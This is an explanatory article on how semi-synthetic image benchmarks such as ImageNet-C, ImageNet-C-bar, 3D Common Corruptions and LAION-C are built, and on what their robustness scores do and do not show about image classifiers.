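# Semi-synthetic image benchmarks: how they are built and what each one tests about robustness

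## What semi-synthetic image benchmarks are and what they measure

A semi-synthetic image benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled pictures that researchers make by altering, recombining or regrouping real images according to a rule. They use it to compare image classifiers, which are programs that take a picture and return a label such as "cow" or "school bus". The benchmark tests robustness, meaning how well a classifier's accuracy holds up when conditions differ from those of its training. Researchers may blur every photo by a known amount, paste an animal onto new scenery, or keep some dog breeds out of the training data and test on those. Because they choose the change, they can attribute a drop in accuracy to it with more confidence than they could with newly collected photographs.

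### Shortcuts and the held-out test

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle a collection of labelled photos, train on one part and test on the rest. The held-out photos are new to the model, but they come from the same places, cameras and photographers as the training photos, so both parts share any quirks of the collection. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed why this matters in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, using simple pictures of stars and moons. In their training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network did well on held-out pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing once the shapes moved. Its results on the held-out pictures therefore could not show whether it had learned to use shape or position.

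The standard example with photographs comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-tagging service on pictures of cows. For cows on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow".

Suppose a model is trained on images of cows on grass and tested on images of cows on beaches. The difference between the training data (the source distribution) and the test data (the target distribution) is called a distribution shift. A cow on sand is still a cow, so the distribution of images, P(X), changes while the rule linking image to label, P(Y|X), stays the same. The cow's body is the core feature, the one that defines the label. The grass is incidental, and its link with "cow" is a spurious correlation. *Invariant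 Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a spurious correlation as one we do not expect to hold in the future as it held in the past. A model that uses the grass in place of the cow has taken a shortcut. The correlation is a property of the data, and not every model trained on that data will exploit it.

Standard training does little to prevent shortcuts. Its name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it looks for the model f with the smallest average loss over n training examples:

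R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is a photo, yᵢ is its label, and the loss L grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula doesn't distinguish the animal from the ground under it. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A rule that uses only the ground is right on 95% of both the training photos and the held-out photos. If the proportions are reversed, it is right on only 5%. Recognising the animals' bodies would lower the training loss further, but only through the 5% of photos that show a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

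A network may also learn both features. In *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) found that their models learned the core features even from heavily biased data, but still followed the misleading cue whenever a test image contained it.

### Why collected photographs leave the cause open

Real photographs of unusual scenes, such as cows on beaches, can show that a model fails but are poor at showing why. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Its error was 19% on new pictures from the same locations and 41% at locations absent from training. When they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, removing most of the scenery, error was 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, so scenery outside the box cannot fully explain the gap.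 In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) note that pictures from such cameras also differ in illumination, colour, camera angle, vegetation and how often each species appears.

The same trouble affects CounterAnimal, a photo set that researchers gathered specifically to study backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as wildlife photos of 45 kinds of animal, divided into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match pictures with captions, was 15 percentage points less accurate on the uncommon photos. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, 8.5 points of the gap remained. The other 6.5 points may not all be due to background,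 because the procedure also cropped each picture to the animal, which evened out differences in size.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a stronger conclusion with a different method. They mapped which regions of each photo drove the prediction of a smaller CLIP model. The model misclassified 32.1% of the common-background photos and 46.6% of the others, but the share they traced to the background was nearly the same in both groups, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Most mistakes were between similar-looking animals, such as labelling a jaguar as a cheetah. The background may still influence a prediction when the map centres on the animal, so its true contribution is uncertain. However, both analyses show that the background does not explain the whole gap.

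### ImageNet and web-scraped training sets

Whether a beach or a blurred photo counts as a shift depends on the training data. For most of these benchmarks, the reference point is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training photos. People checked its images class by class. Newer models train on web-scraped sets such as LAION, which pairs hundreds of millions of images with the text found beside them and is only lightly filtered.

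The way a dataset is curated affects how its images look. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) describes an experiment that used the text attached to ImageNet images to retrieve the LAION images with the most similar text. In almost 70% of classes, the retrieved images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's, which suggests that ImageNet's images were selected by appearance as well as by text.

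For a model trained only on ImageNet, noisy and blurred images are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike anything in its training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that datasets collected from the web already contain such images, so a high score on blurred photos may reflect exposure to similar images in training more than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones. An experiment in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports this concern, though it tested drawings and other renditions rather than noise or blur. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs performed far worse on renditions than models trained on equally large samples that included some.

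### Ways to build a controlled test

The simplest method is to degrade the pixels. A tester adds noise, blur or compression to the photo of the cow at a set strength and changes nothing else. This kind of algorithmic degradation is called a corruption, and ImageNet-C is the best-known collection of corruptions.

Recombination takes an object out of its original background and puts it on a new one. For example, a tester might cut a cow out of a photo along its outline and paste it onto a beach, or onto a pasture from another photo. ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds both use this method.

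A tester can also plant a correlation in the training data and break it at test time, as Colored MNIST does with the colour of handwritten digits. Bissoto and colleagues added a small coloured square to the edge of each photo. At a "training bias" of 70, 70% of one class had a blue square and 30% a red one, with the proportions swapped for the other class. At 50 the square gives no information about the label, and at 100 it predicts the label perfectly. They could then test models on photos with the old colour scheme, a changed scheme, new colours or no square. Models learned to use the square even when the training bias was low, which would be hard to show with photos whose bias can't be controlled.

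A benchmark can also be made by regrouping existing images without changing their pixels. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) merges ImageNet's narrow classes into broad ones and divides the narrow classes between training and test. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. This is a subpopulation shift, in which the broad classes stay the same but the kinds within them change.

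Regrouping real photos counts as semi-synthetic because the shift is artificial. Koh and colleagues judge the realism of a benchmark's data separately from the realism of its split into training and test sets. By that standard, BREEDS has realistic data and a constructed split. Santurkar and colleagues assign its narrow classes to the two sets at random, so cameras and collection methods should not differ systematically between them. Sorting photos by background, as in CounterAnimal, can introduce other differences, because animals in unusual places may also be farther away or in different poses.

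The last approach is to render or generate every image, which makes the benchmark fully synthetic. Graphics software lets a tester set the cow, the ground and the sun separately. Generative models make more lifelike pictures but offer a different kind of control. *Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) uses a model that turns a long list of random numbers into a picture. Its training pictures come from one region of the space of possible lists and its test pictures from another, and it defines the intensity of the shift as the fraction of the test region that lies outside the training region. Classifiers lost accuracy as the intensity grew, even where the pictures looked much the same to a person. The method lets a tester set the amount of change, but it doesn't give what changed a simple name, such as "beach".

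### Testing a finished model or prescribing its training

Some of these benchmarks consist only of a test set. Anyone can run a finished model on them, even one whose training data is secret, so they can test systems already in use. But the tester may not know what was in the training data, which can make a failure hard to explain. If a model fails to recognize cows on beaches, its training data may have had few or no beaches, or many beaches without cows.

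Other designs also prescribe the training set. The version of Waterbirds that *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes puts 95% of training waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, then tests on more balanced combinations. Researchers can trace a failure to the planted correlation and compare training methods that might prevent it. The result is a better measure of a training method than of any product. Researchers also don't fully control what the model learns if it starts from pretrained weights, since a network pretrained on ImageNet carries over what it learned there.

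Researchers sometimes use only the test images from such a benchmark. Rubinstein and colleagues tested CLIP on Waterbirds without training it on the benchmark's training photos, and it scored 83.6% on its worst combination of bird and background. That score reflects associations CLIP learned from its own training data, so it is not comparable with the score of a model trained on the Waterbirds photos as a measure of resistance to their 95% correlation.

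### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Controlled tests also differ in how incidental features change between training and testing. In a correlation shift, the link between a familiar feature and the label changes. For example, grass and sand appear in both training and testing, but in testing grass no longer predicts a cow. In a diversity shift, new conditions appear in testing, such as cows on snow when the training set had no snow.

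Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, gave the two a measure. Let p describe the source and q the target, let y be the label, and let z be a value of an incidental feature. For a feature with a few separate values, such as the type of ground, their definitions become:

D_div = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values of z found in only one of the two sets

D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over values of z found in both

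Both measures lie between 0 and 1, and the square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either the training or the test data. In the cows and camels example, with the 95% link in training, D_cor is 0.45 if each animal stands equally often on grass and sand in the test set, and 0.9 if the test set reverses the link. D_div is zero in both cases. It rises to 0.2 if 40% of the test photos show snow instead, and to 1 if all of them do. Real photos aren't labeled with their incidental features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training photos from test photos and estimate both measures from the features it learns.

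Ye and colleagues compared ERM with training methods designed for shifted data and found that most of those methods beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds of shift. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) add an intermediate case in which a condition is present in training but scarce, such as a few cows on snow. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods and found no method that was best across datasets and shifts.

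The effects also don't simply add up. When Bissoto and colleagues combined their coloured squares with unseen subclasses, the unfamiliar subclasses could make models rely on the squares less. They had expected models to rely on the squares more when the familiar features were missing.

### Three questions for every benchmark

Three questions help in reading any score from a test of this sort:

- What does the maker vary?
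- What does the maker hold fixed?
- What else does the edit change by accident?

For its Waterbirds edit, *Inference Dynamics* replaces the background with one of the opposite type from the same training, validation or test split, and leaves the bird's pixels untouched. It is harder to rule out unintended changes from the edit. A pasted bird may have a visible outline or be lit from the wrong side, and either could cause a model to make errors.

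One safeguard is to include edits that should not change a model's answers. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares its background swaps with "null edits", which flip the picture, shift its colours slightly or crop it a little. If a model's answers change as often after a flip as after a background swap, the background result is weak evidence that the model relies on the background. The benchmark also swaps the bird for one of the other class while keeping the scenery.

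More flexible editing tools make unintended changes to an image harder to rule out. Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark by having an image-editing model place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of setting. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, with almost no loss in some classes and a loss of more than 50 points in others. These drops can be attributed to the change of setting only if the editing model did not also redraw the objects.

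## ImageNet-C: noise, blur, weather and compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation photos. This gives 75 corrupted copies of every photo, each with the photo's original label.

The corruptions fall into four families:

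- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which resemble the errors of a camera sensor in poor light or of a faulty data transfer.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

CIFAR-10-C is built the same way from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. It takes much less compute to run than ImageNet-C, so researchers often use it for experiments that need many models.

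Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train models on the test corruptions, because robustness to one corruption may not carry over to others. Earlier researchers had found, for example, that training on one type of blur was not enough for a model to handle other types. A model trained on all 15 corruptions could therefore score well and still fail on a different one. Researchers may still train with other distortions and with the usual random crops and mirror images. The rule is hard to apply to models trained on web images, because those images probably include similar corruptions.

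### How three of the corruptions work

Each corruption is a short program. The settings below come from yamle, an open-source library that includes an adapted version of the original programs. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every colour value in the photo:

x′ = clip(x + σε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1

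Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The five severities set the noise's standard deviation σ to 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. A typical value moves by about 8% of the full range at the mildest setting, which looks like grain, and by more than a third at the harshest.

Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels along a short line through it. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation grows from 3 pixels at the lowest severity to 15 at the highest. The program picks the direction of the line at random for each photo and blurs every part of the photo the same way, regardless of how far the objects in it were from the camera.

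For fog, the program first draws a random cloud pattern F. It starts with a coarse grid of points, fills in the middle of each square with the average of the corners plus a random offset, and repeats this on smaller and smaller squares with smaller offsets. It then blends the cloud into the photo:

x′ = (x + cF) · m / (m + c)

Here m is the brightest value in the photo, and c rises from 1.5 to 3 with severity. The final fraction keeps the result in range but also reduces the photo's contrast. If m is 1, the photo keeps 40% of its contrast at the lowest severity and 25% at the highest. Each photo gets its own cloud, but the fog doesn't get thicker with distance.

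### Average damage and worst-case damage

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over a set C of corruptions:

average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Here f is the model, x a photo, y its label and c(x) the damaged photo. The program that makes the damage knows nothing about the model. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst small change δ that an attacker could find for this particular model:

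minimum over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

The limit b keeps the change small, often too small for a person to notice.

The two kinds of robustness are related. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out the link for a linear model, which separates classes with a flat boundary. If such a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies of a photo, its nearest mistake lies at a distance of

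d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 colour values, so a typical noisy copy lies about 5.54 away from the original. The nearest mistake is therefore more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy copy, even though 99% of noisy copies cause no trouble. Ford and colleagues found that real neural networks came close to this relation. A model can thus do very well on random noise and still be easy to attack, so a good ImageNet-C score is no evidence of security.

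### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every model with AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Let E(s,c) be the percentage of photos that a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c)

with sums over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values of CE, usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

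The relative corruption error first subtracts each model's error on clean photos:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions.

Suppose a model gets 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of photos wrong at the five severities of fog, and AlexNet gets 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% wrong. The model's corruption error is 200/350, or 57%, which looks like a large improvement over AlexNet. If the clean errors are 15% for the model and 43.5% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error, which subtracts each model's clean error at every severity, is (200 − 75)/(350 − 217.5), or 94%.

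The two figures differ because the new model already had a much lower error than AlexNet on images without fog. Fog raises the new model's average error by 25 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.5 points it adds to AlexNet's. Corruption error is more useful for choosing a model to use in fog, since it reflects how many mistakes the model will make. Relative corruption error is closer to what researchers mean by robustness.

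### What the first tests found

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested models trained only on clean ImageNet photos. These are some of their results, which now serve mainly as history:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

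ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is relative to AlexNet's errors, so it is not the percentage of damaged photos ResNet-50 got wrong. Multiplying its 15 scores by AlexNet's error rates and averaging the results gives that percentage, which is about 61%, compared with 23.9% on clean photos.

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half while relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed over those years, and that newer networks did better on damaged photos mostly because they did better on all photos. Their results include exceptions. DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean photos but fewer on damaged ones, and the much larger ResNeXt-101 improved on every measure.

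They suggested that even larger networks might bring further gains. However, in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested networks ranging from early designs to recent large pretrained models and found that robustness did not necessarily grow with the size of the model or its training set. Where larger models were more robust, the improvement was negligible relative to the extra computing they needed.

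Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried cleaning up the photos with a standard noise-removal filter before classification. This made ResNet-50 worse overall, raising its mCE from 76.7 to 82.1, which a test on noise alone could have missed. They suspect that the filter also removed fine detail from photos with other kinds of damage, which would cancel the benefit on noisy ones.

### ImageNet-P and unstable answers

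The same paper introduced ImageNet-P, which measures whether a model's prediction stays the same while a photo changes slightly. Each photo becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames. The benchmark uses ten kinds of change. In one, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame, and in others it slowly tilts, brightens or changes size.

The score is the flip probability, which is the share of neighbouring frames on which the model's top answer differs. For m sequences of n frames each:

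FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁) ]

The term in square brackets is 1 when the answer changes and 0 otherwise, and j runs from 2 to n. Noise frames have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean first frame. ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when photos gradually changed size.

The flip probability does not depend on the correct label. A model that predicted the same class for every frame would score zero, the best possible value, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

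### Problems with the score

The mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. Ideally the weights would match how often each kind of damage occurs in use, but those frequencies differ between a doorbell camera and a hospital scanner. The corruptions also overlap. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), which tested vision-language models on damaged photos, used only one type of noise because the different types had very similar effects. Any method that helps with noise therefore improves three of the 15 scores.

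Average accuracy across corruptions can mislead someone who needs a model for one particular condition, such as fog. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on photos with added Gaussian noise and tested it on 11 other corruptions. Its average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 52.6%, but its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on altered contrast. About two-thirds of the net gain came from shot noise and impulse noise, which are similar to the noise used in training.

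Using AlexNet as the baseline adds another set of weights. Its average error ranges from 56.5% under changed brightness to 92.3% under impulse noise. Because the mCE divides by these numbers, one percentage point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. A different baseline would change the weights and could change the ranking of two models with similar scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless write that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into a plain average error.

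The relative mCE is more fragile because some of its denominators are small. JPEG compression adds only 17 points to AlexNet's error and about 23 to ResNet-50's, for a relative score of 132. Gaussian noise adds 47 points to ResNet-50's error, about twice as many, but the relative score is only 104 because it raises AlexNet's error by nearly as much. AlexNet also gets 43.5% of clean photos wrong, so a corruption can add at most 56.5 points to its error, compared with 76 for ResNet-50. This difference may partly explain the finding that robustness barely changed.

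Corruption may also make an image's label invalid. If a person could not name the object in the corrupted image, a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model. *SwordBench* leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object, and *Know What You do Not Know* leaves out motion and zoom blur because they may change the meaning of a picture.

### Extra compression in the saved files

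Hendrycks and Dietterich released the ImageNet-C photos as lightly compressed JPEG files, which added a second, unintended corruption. A photo with Gaussian noise, for example, also has some compression damage. They mention this in their paper, and the effect seems minor because people can hardly see the difference.

Compression has a large effect on some models. Ford and colleagues tested their noise-trained network on the most severe Gaussian noise. It was right 57% of the time when they applied the noise in memory and passed the images straight to the network, but 10% of the time on the released, compressed files. It correctly identified one image of a space shuttle with 99% confidence before compression, but called it a submarine afterwards.

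The compression also changes comparisons between models and can even reverse them. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, noise training raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on images corrupted in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the released files. On the mildest fog, noise training lowered accuracy by about 2 points in memory but raised it by about 1.5 points on the released files.

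*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) handles the problem by treating the in-memory and saved versions as separate tests. Testers can also make their own in-memory versions with a package such as PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, which applies the corruptions to any suitable photo. They should not compare the results with published scores from the released files. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because its creators saved it uncompressed.

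### When training resembles the test

The rule against training on the test corruptions still allows training on similar ones. Many methods for improving ImageNet-C scores use data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the photos. Researchers usually remove any alteration that also appears in the test. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) examines whether removing them is enough.

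In a first experiment, researchers trained CIFAR-10 models with one kind of alteration each and tested them on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Models trained on geometric changes, such as shifting the picture sideways, did much better than a model trained on clean photos, but those trained on colour changes did not. This is probably because the training method overlays several altered copies of a photo, and overlaid shifted copies look blurred.

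To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues ran photos through an ordinary trained network and recorded how each alteration changed the network's internal features, on average. They then took the distance between the test corruption and the closest training alteration:

d = minimum over a of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) ‖

Here f(a) is the change in features that a training alteration a causes, and f(c) is the change that the test corruption c causes. The comparison uses the closest alteration rather than the average one because occasional training on similar alterations is enough. In models trained on a mix of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise had almost disappeared from the mix.

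They computed this distance for 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, combinations closer to the corruption tended to give lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The correlation was weak for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Mintun and colleagues then built a new test called ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"). They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were least like those in ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles, wave patterns and the ripples of light seen through water. They set the severities so that a network with standard training would find the new test about as hard as the old one. The table shows plain error rates for ResNet-50, not mCE:

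| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C̄ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |

AugMix, which blends several simple alterations, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of a photo, score equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage over standard training, while Patch Gaussian keeps only about 1 of its nearly 9 points. AutoAugment, which uses a learned mix of alterations, has a small advantage on ImageNet-C and keeps most of it on the new corruptions.

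The new test does not seem to be harder in general, since Mintun and colleagues found no consistent decline in five other strong models that do not rely mainly on augmentation. But the resemblance between augmentations and the ImageNet-C corruptions may not fully explain the results. Training on photos repainted in artistic styles also helped less on the new test, although such pictures look nothing like those corruptions.

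The results on ImageNet-C̄ also depend on which corruptions it includes. If two of its ten corruptions were removed, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would perform almost the same as standard training. Mintun and colleagues argue that researchers should treat corruption types as a small sample and hold some back for a final check. ImageNet-C comes with four extra corruptions for tuning models, but these include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which are too similar to the main 15 to show whether a method works on a wider range of corruptions.

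### Adding depth to the scene

ImageNet-C also corrupts every photo as if the scene were flat. Real fog is thicker in front of distant objects, and a moving camera blurs near objects more than far ones. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of 20 corruptions, most of which take the scene's 3D structure into account.

Their fog follows a standard formula from optics:

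I(x) = R(x) · t(x) + A · (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β d(x))

R is the clear photo, A is the colour of the light in the air, d is the distance to the object at pixel x, and β sets the thickness of the fog. The quantity t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. If half the light from an object 10 metres away gets through, only a quarter gets through from 20 metres.

For motion blur, their program uses the depth of each pixel to turn the photo into a cloud of points in space. It moves a virtual camera through the cloud, fills in the gaps behind objects, and combines the views. Other corruptions keep only the near or far part of a scene in focus, add lamps that cast shadows, or move the viewpoint so that one object hides part of another, such as a plant in front of a fridge.

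Some of these effects need a full 3D model of the scene, which ordinary photos lack. For ImageNet, Kar and colleagues used a neural network to estimate depth from each photo. In a separate test on scenes with known depth, a model's errors with estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors with true depth. The ImageNet version has fewer corruptions. Wang and colleagues list 12, which do not include hidden objects or changes of viewpoint.

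Models rank in a broadly similar but not identical order on the flat and 3D versions of ImageNet-C. For example, ANT, which trains a model on noise that a second network learns to make harmful, beats AugMix on the flat version but only matches it on the 3D one. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that ANT lost more of its benefit than AugMix on unfamiliar corruptions.

There is limited evidence that the 3D effects are realistic. Kar and colleagues compared their focus blur with that of Adobe After Effects, a professional video program, on 200 images. A model that estimates the orientation of surfaces made errors on the two versions that had a correlation of 0.80, higher than for the flat blur. This supports only one effect on one task, and the standard was another program rather than a real lens.

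They also trained on some of the 3D effects. Adding these to the flat corruptions in training cut error on the After Effects images by about a quarter. But the added effects included focus blur, which is what the After Effects images test, so some of the gain may come from the kind of overlap that Mintun and colleagues measured. On OASIS, a set of ordinary photos, error rose slightly, from 23.7 to 24.7 degrees, though results on that set vary widely.

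## LAION-C and corruption tests for models trained on web images

Web-scraped training data probably already contains the kinds of image corruption that ImageNet-C tests. When Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions, they easily found images that looked like the test images.

A model may score well on blurred photos because it saw similar blur in training. This doesn't matter if the model will only be used on blurred photos, but such a score gives no reason to expect good results on kinds of damage the model hasn't seen.

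Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test models on unfamiliar distortions. These distortions are so artificial that they should be rare even among hundreds of millions of web images.

### How LAION-C is made

LAION-C merges 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat, bottle and musical instrument, and uses 273 ImageNet validation photos for each. Applying six distortions at five intensities to every photo gives 131,040 images. The small number of classes lets people take the same test, since people can't choose quickly among 1,000 labels. With 16 classes, random guessing scores 6.25%.

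| Distortion | What the program does | Mildest to strongest setting | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photo of similar average colour | Tile size 4 to 28 | Edges and texture |
| Glitched | Slides random rectangles sideways and offsets the colour channels | 4 rectangles moved by 8% of the width, to 20 moved by 200% | Layout and texture |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the photo as short, bent lines in the local average colour | 224 columns to 60 | Texture and outlines |
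| Geometric shapes | Covers the photo with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes | View of the whole object, and colour |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photos | 100 to 1,200 patches | View of the whole object |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the squares in a 14-by-14 grid | Change of 50 to as much as 255 | Even lighting |

Several of these distortions target known weaknesses of neural networks. Many networks rely heavily on surface texture, which the glitches and vertical lines destroy. Mosaics and stickers leave plenty of clean texture from the wrong objects, so a model has to use the whole image. The geometric shapes test whether a model can recognise a partly hidden object, which even infants can do.

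Li and colleagues set the strongest intensity of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized model would do no better than guessing. At that intensity, the shapes hide 93% of the object on average and the stickers hide 92%.

### Are the distortions really unfamiliar?

The search of LAION is the first of three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. It shows that LAION contains images like those in ImageNet-C, but it is weaker evidence that LAION lacks images like those in LAION-C, because people share photo mosaics and glitch art online. Li and colleagues based their glitch program on a public tool for making glitch art.

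Li and colleagues also compared the difficulty of the two tests using versions with the same 16 classes, and the models did much worse on LAION-C. They reason that if models solve a test almost perfectly, either they generalise very well or the test resembles their training data, so a harder test is more likely to be unfamiliar. However, a distortion can also be hard because it removes information. Li and colleagues chose their distortions partly for being difficult and then tuned the strength, so the low scores are partly a result of the test's design.

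The third comparison uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how much two image collections differ. A trained network turns every image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content and appearance. FID then compares the average (μ) and the covariance (Σ) of the features in the two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The covariance describes how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two collections with the same average and covariance have an FID of zero. Using CLIP features, Li and colleagues found an FID of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

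FID compares whole collections of images, so a rare kind of image hardly affects it. If one in 10,000 of 400 million training images were a mosaic, the model would have trained on 40,000 mosaics, but the FID would barely change. A familiar kind of corruption can also raise the FID if it is severe, and no FID threshold separates familiar test sets from unfamiliar ones.

Together, the three results make it likely that LAION-C is less familiar to models trained on web images than ImageNet-C is. None of them measures how many similar images were in a particular model's training data.

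### How models score, and whether the images are solvable

LAION-C separates models that have similar accuracy on clean photos. Li and colleagues tested 58 models. In their main results table, the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos ranges from 77.3% to 90.1%, while their average accuracy on LAION-C ranges from 19.2% for an older DenseNet to 67.5% for EVA, a very large vision transformer.

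The LAION-C paper reports that scores on its benchmark have a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points among nine models pretrained on the same web data, against about 10 on other popular tests. This spread probably includes differences between intensity levels as well as between models, because the four models with that pretraining in the main table have averages between only 36.4% and 57.3%.

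LAION-C ranks models in mostly the same order as the older ImageNet-C. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means that they put about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

Low scores would not show poor robustness if the distortions had erased everything that identifies the object. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based model on more than 336,000 training images with the LAION-C distortions. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning, along with the best human and model results. All figures are percentages averaged over the five intensities.

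| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Best person | Best model in the main table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 63.4 | 98.6 |

The gains show that the images still contain enough information to predict most labels, though that information may not come from the object itself. When stickers hide nearly all of a boat, a model can still use the strip of water beside it, and Li and colleagues think the fine-tuned model probably relies on such shortcuts. The experiment also shows how quickly training on the distortions would spoil the test, so they ask other researchers not to train on LAION-C.

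### Comparison with people

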